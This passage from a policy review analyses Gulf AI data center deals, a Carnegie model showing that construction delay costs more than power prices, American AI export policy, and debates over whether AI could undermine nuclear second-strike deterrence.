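Supporters of the deals put more weight on what the Gulf states might do if Washington refused them. In *Why the US should build data centers in Dubai and Riyadh*, Soliman (2025) argued that the UAE and Saudi Arabia had already shown a preference for American technology and could use it to serve emerging markets in Asia and Africa. He also repeated his 2023 warning that turning them away would help China. In a December 2025 report for the Middle East Institute, he proposed treating the Gulf states as trusted AI allies with faster approvals, and the UAE received roughly that treatment seven months later.

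In early March 2026, during the American and Israeli war with Iran, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the UAE and damaged a third in Bahrain. In a video released a month later, Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a target and showed its location on a map.

Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, replied that the Gulf's advantages had not changed. Its governments can invest for decades, its energy is cheap, and its location reduces latency, the delay between a user's request and the response. He puts the round trip to South Asia at 25–40 milliseconds from the Gulf and 150–200 from the American East Coast. The Carnegie researchers think latency matters little for most AI uses today but may matter more for applications such as industrial robots and live translation.

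He also argued that air defenses had worked. By May 6, Iran had launched 2,201 ballistic missiles and 5,208 drones, and about 95 percent of them had failed to hit anything, but there were still 403 impacts. The average is also a poor guide to the risk to one large building whose location Iran has published, because Iran can aim many weapons at it. In July, Iran hit Amazon's sites in Bahrain again.

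Soliman addressed this by recommending spreading data centers out, duplicating their power and cooling, and giving them the same air defense priority as energy facilities. The UAE seems to be doing something similar. Stan (2026), in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, relays a Reuters report that planners want to replace the single campus with smaller sites across the country, some of them underground. Reuters could not establish whether anyone had approved the plan or how it would affect the cost and schedule.

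Finding customers may be the harder problem. Soliman concedes that American cloud companies tolerate less risk than Gulf governments, though he expects projects to pick up once the outlook is clearer. Winston Ma, an AI investor and New York University professor, told Fattah and colleagues that without long-term commitments from those companies the projects could become "high-tech real estate with empty servers". Khazna, the G42-backed developer of the Abu Dhabi campus, said it had seen no drop in demand.

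### What a year's delay costs

In *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie paper from June, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) tried to quantify what makes a country attractive for data centers. They modeled a hypothetical 100-megawatt data center in ten countries: Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the UAE, the United Kingdom and the United States. For each country, the model takes twelve years of revenue, subtracts the cost of chips, construction, electricity, staff and taxes, and adds an estimate of what the business would be worth at the end. It discounts future money at about 6 percent a year. The model values the American data center at roughly $10 billion.

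Their main finding is that time to power, the time from project approval to running chips, matters more than any other cost or policy factor they examined:

| Change to the American data center | Loss of value |
| --- | --- |
| One-year delay | about $550 million |
| Electricity prices double | $441 million |
| Typical state tax incentives end | $338 million |
| 20 percent tariff on servers, with 60 percent of it passed on to buyers | $172 million |

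Electricity matters less than one might expect because it costs less than 5 percent of revenue in the model. Chips and other IT equipment make up about 80 percent of the upfront cost, and their price is similar everywhere.

A simple calculation gives nearly the same figure for delay. At a 6 percent discount rate, if all the costs and revenues of a $10 billion project move back a year, its value today falls by $570 million, to about $9.43 billion. The finding therefore depends heavily on the discount rate. At about 4.6 percent, other things equal, a year's delay would cost no more than a doubling of electricity prices would. The paper also says that a developer that gets chips sooner can build better AI models sooner, but the model's inputs do not include this benefit.

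Before the war, the UAE ranked first, 3.5 percent ahead of the United States. A typical project took about 22 months there, against 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. The researchers then tried two war scenarios:

- In a short war, construction takes six months longer, non-IT construction costs rise 10 percent, and war insurance costs 0.5 percent of capital spending a year. The UAE loses first place and ends up 1.7 percent behind the United States.
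- In a prolonged war, the delay is a year, those construction costs rise 20 percent, and insurance costs 1 percent. The UAE falls to sixth, 7.8 percent behind.

Delay explains only part of the UAE's drop to sixth, since the paper ranks the country fourth if the war just slows it by a year and a half. Insurance could also cost more than the researchers assumed. They cite an estimate that war cover in the Gulf had risen to $5 million for every $100 million insured, five times the rate in their prolonged scenario.

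The Abu Dhabi campus offers a rough check on the delays. Its first two buildings took less than 19 months from announcement to completion and were finished two to five months later than promised before the war. That delay is closer to the short-war scenario than to the long one, and the total time is shorter than the model's pre-war average for the UAE. But this is the country's flagship project, and officials can order state-owned utilities to put AI first, so ordinary projects may have fared worse.

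The model has other limits, many of which the researchers acknowledge. They relied mostly on public data and had only moderate-to-low confidence in their timelines outside the United States. The American figure also involved judgment. Projects in their sample averaged 13 months with on-site power and 25 months on the grid, and the researchers raised these to 18 and 30 to be cautious. That five-month increase is larger than the two-month gap between the United States and the UAE. The timelines leave out early planning and land permits, and the ten countries do not include Saudi Arabia.

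The most doubtful assumption for the Gulf is that a data center earns the same revenue everywhere. A 5 percent rise in revenue adds about 8.5 percent to the project's value, so a similar fall would presumably reduce that value by more than a one-year delay would. The war scenarios change only costs and timing, so they understate the damage if Ma is right about customers.

### Building among allies

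The researchers argue that if delay is the main problem, governments should remove it instead of subsidizing a profitable industry. They propose fast-tracking approval for projects that use clean energy or pay for grid upgrades. They also propose charging developers to hold a place in the grid connection queue, because industry insiders say two-thirds of data center requests vanish when developers have to pay. Finally, they want data centers to use less power at peak times. The International Energy Agency estimates that if data centers could do this 1 percent of the time, the American and European grids could support another 110 gigawatts of data centers.

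Abroad, they propose a loose coalition of democracies that would speed up one another's investments, share research on AI safety, and perhaps give members better access to chips. The Diffusion rule is one model, though they would prefer to negotiate the terms with allies.

They argue that the United States needs such partners partly because "the physical constraints are too binding" for it to build alone. In 2025 they called worries about American energy overblown, but they now point to waits of more than two years for large transformers and to a leading turbine maker that has sold out through 2028, neither of which faster permits would fix quickly. Legislators in Virginia, Georgia and Oklahoma have also proposed bills to block new data centers.

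The change is smaller than it appears from the two quotations. In the same month as the "overblown" remark, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy objected to an American monopoly on chips, partly because companies would struggle to power enough data centers without sites in allied countries. The remark answered people who thought the United States needed the Gulf's energy. The 2026 paper still attributes most delays to policy, and cites an OpenAI site in Texas that got a permit for gas turbines within two weeks.

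They also changed their view of the Gulf's energy. In 2025 they wrote that the Gulf states "certainly have the money and energy" for their plans, but in 2026 they doubted that the region could build at the scale the world needs. The two views can be compatible. Running constantly, the 5-gigawatt campus would use about 44 terawatt-hours a year, or 5 to 6 percent of the roughly 800 that the Gulf countries generated in 2023. It would be a heavy load for the UAE alone, equal to a quarter of current demand according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*. AI data centers may need 100 gigawatts worldwide by 2030, which would take more electricity than the whole region generated in 2023.

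In both years they favored letting American companies build some data centers in the Gulf, but putting more of the foreign expansion in countries like Canada, Australia and the Nordic states.

That could be difficult. In their own model, Germany and South Korea need 40 months or more to do what the UAE did in 22. Companies will not wait for them out of loyalty, and Washington has weakened the incentive it could offer, because the UAE has been in the same export category since July 2026 as many of the allies that would get preferential access to chips. Some allies are also working with the Gulf themselves. France, for example, is pursuing a data center venture with the UAE worth more than $30 billion, backed by the Emirati investment fund MGX.

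## How AI changes the power of states: markets, compute and nuclear deterrence (July 2025 to 2026)

The disputes over chips and data centers rest on the assumption that AI will make some states stronger than others. From July 2025, Winter-Levy and several co-authors examined more closely how that might happen. A state might gain influence by selling AI abroad, or bargaining power by hosting the data centers that run it. In the extreme case, AI might let a state destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could fire them.

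### Influence through sales

In *The Other AI Race* (2025), Winter-Levy and Marianne Lu, a researcher at Stanford, argue that the United States could build the best models and still lose much of the developing world to China. They reason that a government putting its services online only needs a cheap model that works. Chinese cloud providers in Southeast Asia typically charge 20 to 40 percent less than American ones. Most of the best Chinese models are free to download, and DeepSeek's can run on Huawei chips that are worse than Nvidia's but good enough for many routine tasks. Alibaba's Qwen3 models reportedly support 119 languages and dialects, against twelve for Meta's Llama 4. Lu and Winter-Levy allow that some of this may be marketing, but even marketing would show that Alibaba wants customers who speak those languages.

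Early sales matter because countries tend to stay with their first supplier when switching would cost money, as supporters of promotion had argued in 2024. That supplier can also influence the country's rules on privacy and model safety. If China builds a data center and insists on Chinese technical standards, competitors will find it harder to connect their products. Chinese state banks help Chinese suppliers by lending with few explicit conditions, often to borrowers whom Western lenders would turn down.

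This works better for data centers than for models. A government that runs DeepSeek on rented American servers can replace it with another free model fairly easily. DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded in 140 markets soon after its release, but that is weak evidence of lasting influence.

Lu and Winter-Levy would concentrate American support on Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria. Nigeria has more than 19,000 tech startups, but no big American cloud company had built a full-scale data center there. Most of these countries deal with both the United States and China and will keep doing so. Lu and Winter-Levy accept this because the alternative is to settle for smaller countries like Costa Rica and Uruguay.

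They want the government's export lenders to take more risk and put more money into AI. Between 2020 and 2023, a lending program meant to help American firms compete with China gave 88 percent of its support to renewable energy and wireless communications, leaving less than 12 percent for eight other sectors, including AI. In return for American technology, Washington should ask for narrow concessions, such as removing Chinese networking equipment from sensitive systems, rather than a break with China. American companies should also answer each Chinese open model with one of their own that is as good or slightly better. Officials should lecture less about China and help more with local problems.

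Two days after the article appeared, Trump ordered the creation of the American AI Exports Program, which offers financing, faster export licenses and diplomatic help to companies selling packages of chips, models and applications. Winter-Levy and his co-authors assessed the program in *America's AI Exports Program*, a March 2026 report for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. They found that the two likely lenders had about $305 billion for all their projects over the next six years. By comparison, big American cloud companies expected to invest $650 billion in AI in 2026 alone.

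The report also warns against building too much. Microsoft and G42 announced a 1-gigawatt data center in Kenya in May 2024, but construction had reportedly not begun by September 2025, partly because it had too few customers. The report proposes judging the program by how much customers use the data centers and whether they renew their contracts. It favors cloud services run by American companies over chip sales, because the operator can check who its customers are and cut them off. It also drops India from the priority list, since China is not a major competitor there and American companies are investing anyway.

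One of their footnotes makes the Chinese hardware threat look small for now. Huawei and the Chinese AI company iFlytek advertise a ready-made AI system to nearly 70 countries. If they had sold one to each, the total would be about 1,120 chips.

In March, the U.S. Department of Commerce invited proposals in *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026), and the law firm Baker Botts gives companies' deadline as 90 days from April 1. Just Security objected that the invitation named no target countries and did not define the "national interest" by which officials would judge proposals. That leaves open where to compete, the question Lu and Winter-Levy thought Washington had to answer. The November 2026 rule on remote access then added license requirements for Brazil, Indonesia and Thailand, which IFP had suggested as early markets, though the rule's exclusion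 for American companies favors the American-run clouds the report recommended.

Buyers may object to the same features that attract Washington to those clouds. CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026) argues that the program's success may depend on how well it meets other countries' demands for control over their own AI. The IFP report suggests building data centers inside the buyer's country and using confidential computing, which protects data while a chip is processing it. This would keep a foreign operator from reading a ministry's files, but the operator could still turn off the service.

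### What a host country gains

In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that hosting data centers gives a government some of that control. Data centers are large and stay in one place, so the host can inspect and tax them, and require the operator to take local partners or keep data in the country. The tax revenue could become important if AI shifts income from workers to companies, because a country that hosted none of those companies would lose income tax and get little in return. The armed forces could also train and run models at home, without sending secrets abroad or risking being cut off by a foreign provider in a crisis.

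The authors also compare a group of host countries to OPEC, the oil exporters' organization. They think even a single-digit percentage of the world's computing power could be enough to do real harm if the hosts could credibly threaten to take it offline. But carrying out the threat would hurt the hosts too, because the idle chips would go out of date and companies would hesitate to build again in a country that had switched off their servers. The hosts would also have little computing power to bargain with. In 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters and China had 14 percent, which left roughly 11 percent for everyone else.

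The authors concede that foreign owners and suppliers keep much of the control. The host country doesn't automatically control models trained in its territory, it needs foreign chips, and a local copy of an AI system falls behind without updates from its developer. According to IFP, American companies account for more than half of all investment in AI data centers outside the United States. In an American-run data center in Indonesia, each side would therefore have leverage over the other. The American side probably has more, because the company could serve its customers from another country more easily than Indonesia could replace the chips.

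Winter-Levy and Anton Leicht, another Carnegie fellow, wrote about countries in this position in "The AI Divide", a February 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay. Observatorio Global UDLAP's summary, *How U.S.-Chinese Competition Could Leave Most Countries Behind*, lists their options as siding with one power, playing the two off against each other, or paying for more independence. None is easy, and the columnist Gideon Rachman considers smaller nations already dangerously dependent in *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026).

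*The Compute Coalition* also gives a reason to care whether the hosts are democracies. Authoritarian rulers have needed skilled workers, who may demand political rights, and strong armies, which may turn on them. AI could do some of the workers' jobs and make it cheaper to watch everybody else. *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026), a Carnegie report whose lead author is Steve Feldstein, points out that activists can also use AI to organize and expose corruption. That is a good answer to the worry about surveillance but a weaker one to the worry about workers, because a strike loses much of its force if a ruler can keep the economy going without the strikers. Still, a ruler doesn't have to host a giant data center to benefit, and might get much of the same benefit from rented computing power and a downloaded model.

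### Can AI defeat nuclear deterrence?

However rich AI makes a country, a nuclear-armed rival can still threaten to destroy its cities. Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, considered whether AI could change this in a *Foreign Affairs* essay, *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* They discussed the question at length in a March 2026 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours. Winter-Levy noted that the American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has little power to make Russia give way on the issues Russia cares about most. When both sides have nuclear weapons, the outcome depends more on which side will risk escalation than on which is richer.

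This protection depends on a second-strike capability, the ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one. An attacker could try to find and destroy every enemy weapon at once, which strategists call a "splendid first strike". It could also disable the networks that carry launch orders, or shoot down the missiles that survive.

Submarines are the hardest targets. They hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly listen for them. Nuclear submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided underwater. AI could help find them by combining faint signals from sonar, from sensors that detect a steel hull's effect on the Earth's magnetic field, and from satellites that look for wakes. Underwater drones could then follow any submarines detected. But covering even part of the ocean would take an enormous number of drones, most of which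 can't stay out long or communicate far without giving themselves away. The defender can also jam sensors, play recordings of submarines through underwater speakers, and guard the waters near its own coast. Winter-Levy cites the researcher Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least twenty years.

The Soviet Union lost this contest, at least temporarily, from the 1960s to the 1980s, when the US Navy was good at tracking its submarines. They were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. Even then, the Navy could not have destroyed the whole Soviet arsenal.

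Russia and China also put missiles on trucks, which hide under bridges and in tunnels and move at night or under cloud. AI is better suited to finding these, because the United States probably has more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can go through. Software that recognized the launchers could greatly shrink the area an attacker had to search and bombard. But the countermeasures are cheap and don't require advanced AI. A defender can hang netting over roads, build decoy trucks, drive faster, or in a crisis shoot down satellites.

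Missile defense has to stop whatever is left. Defenders have less than half an hour to track missiles flying at twenty times the speed of sound and hit them with interceptors. Winter-Levy mentioned an American plan that might cost $3.5 trillion over twenty years and stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's. AI could predict trajectories better, help design lighter interceptors, and learn to tell warheads from decoys. But it would need data on the decoys, which rivals can hide or falsify in their missile tests. Decoys are also much cheaper than interceptors. Even a perfect missile defense wouldn't stop other weapons, such as Poseidon, Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo.

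Winter-Levy is least sure about command networks. Some bunkers are 700 metres underground, so knowing where they are doesn't help an attacker much, but AI might find a way into the networks' software. A cyberattack could at least delay retaliation while the attacker hunted for submarines and launchers. But it would be hard to test without alarming the target, and it might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry sealed instructions from the prime minister for use if the country has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system known as Dead Hand to retaliate automatically if its leaders were killed.

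The attacker has to succeed at nearly all of this at once. If it must find ten submarines and has an independent 95 percent chance of finding each, it will find all ten only about 60 percent of the time, and one surviving submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. Even with a 99 percent chance of finding each, it would miss at least one about one time in ten.

The success rate an attacker needs is partly a political question. Many academics think that destroying 90 percent of Russia's weapons would be pointless, because the rest could still devastate the United States. American policy has long given more weight to damage limitation, the idea that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. On that view, AI could make American threats more believable without making a first strike safe. Lalwani doubted that a president would stake everything on a system nobody could fully test,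 and Winter-Levy pointed out that when the United States alone had nuclear weapons, it did not attack the Soviet Union.

They both make an exception for very rapid AI progress, because deterrence could fail for a time if one country's AI improved faster than its rivals could adapt. Winter-Levy thought the most worrying advance might be one that nobody could see, such as software that suddenly got much more out of intelligence the United States already collected.

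### Pimpale's case for a large lead

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that cost has protected deterrence more than physics has. He lists six things an attacker must do: prevent the enemy from launching on warning; destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and silos; stop the surviving missiles; and overcome the taboo on using nuclear weapons. All six are possible in principle, but doing them on the necessary scale has been too expensive.

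Pimpale expects AI to change this by the mid-2030s by doing most of the design and office work in military production. If stopping a $1 million missile takes a $10 million interceptor, the defender runs out of money first. If AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the missile still costs $1 million, buying interceptors makes sense.

That example needs costs to fall a hundredfold, but the article forecasts only a tenfold fall. An interceptor would then cost $1 million, the same as the missile. In an earlier essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale puts the accuracy of current American interceptors at 55 percent. If each shot is independent, a defender would need four interceptors for a 96 percent chance of stopping one missile, plus more for any decoys.

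Even a tenfold fall looks difficult on Pimpale's figures. At the two rocket companies the article examines, research and overhead make up roughly half to 70 percent of spending. Eliminating both would make their products two to three times cheaper, so the rest of the fall would have to come from cheaper production. Pimpale has some evidence that it could. A device satellites use to find their orientation can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Imposing a bad exchange rate on the attacker might be enough for the United States against Russia, but China could afford to keep building missiles anyway.

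The earlier essay answers the search problem better. In peacetime, most mobile launchers are in garrison and most submarines are in port, so an attacker that struck without warning would have to find only the few submarines at sea. Pimpale suggests looking for them with radar satellites and with lasers that can detect submarines within 200 metres of the surface in clear weather, then following them with drones.

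But the plan also depends on missile defense, for which Pimpale imagines about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. These would be much harder to hide than software for analysing intelligence, and a rival that saw them going up would have years to send more submarines to sea and keep its launchers moving. Pimpale suggests that an attacker might disguise some orbital weapons, for example as data centers in space, but admits that spies might find out.

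The remaining disagreement is largely about speed and certainty. Pimpale estimates that a country with a big enough lead could be ready in two to five years, and that its AI would find a response to each countermeasure faster than the defender could invent another. Winter-Levy and Lalwani give more weight to the defender's cheap options and the political and bureaucratic delays that would slow the attacker even after a breakthrough. Their argument is more persuasive if the rival has noticed the danger, and Pimpale's is if it hasn't. Pimpale is also right that partial missile defense would reduce the need for a perfect first strike. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* takes the middle position that a large technological lead could make such a strike possible, but not certain enough to justify the risk.

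Edward Geist of RAND, whom Lalwani cited, thinks AI could help defenders more than attackers. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes his view that AI could improve deception and act as a "fog of war machine". If he is right, attackers would get more data from better sensors, but better decoys would keep them from being more certain of it.

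Either way, a country that merely fears for its weapons may let junior officers launch them, or decide to fire as soon as its sensors report an attack. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, conclude that the winner of the AI race either won't "rule the world", because deterrence still works, or will have made the world much more dangerous for everyone, including itself. Lalwani recommended checking nuclear systems for weaknesses that AI could exploit, toning down talk of a race, and putting more effort into arms control. The presidents of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen in November 2026, but Rachman writes that they agreed on nothing significant.

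### Wealth without the power to disarm

AI could therefore shift a great deal of wealth and influence without letting one nuclear power disarm another. But only nine countries have nuclear weapons. Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria do not, so they cannot threaten nuclear retaliation if a foreign supplier cuts off their chips or cloud services. For them, dependence on American or Chinese AI matters much more than whether submarines stay hidden.

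Nuclear weapons don't protect their owners from everything either, since no government could credibly threaten nuclear war over a foreign company's takeover of its cloud market. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* raises the possibility that a stronger state could weaken a rival so gradually that no single step would justify retaliation. Winter-Levy replies to such arguments that economic pressure, cyberattacks and propaganda have a poor record against nuclear-armed states. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic power and still can't make it do what they want. But North Korea has unusually little trade to lose. A nuclear power that ran its economy on a rival's AI would have much more to lose, which is a good reason for China to keep making its own chips even while they are worse than Nvidia's.

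The economic gains could also weaken deterrence later. The country with the most computing power would probably be best able to design and pay for satellites, drones and interceptors. If Pimpale is even partly right about costs, a long lead in AI could slowly become a military one, though rivals would probably see much of the buildup.
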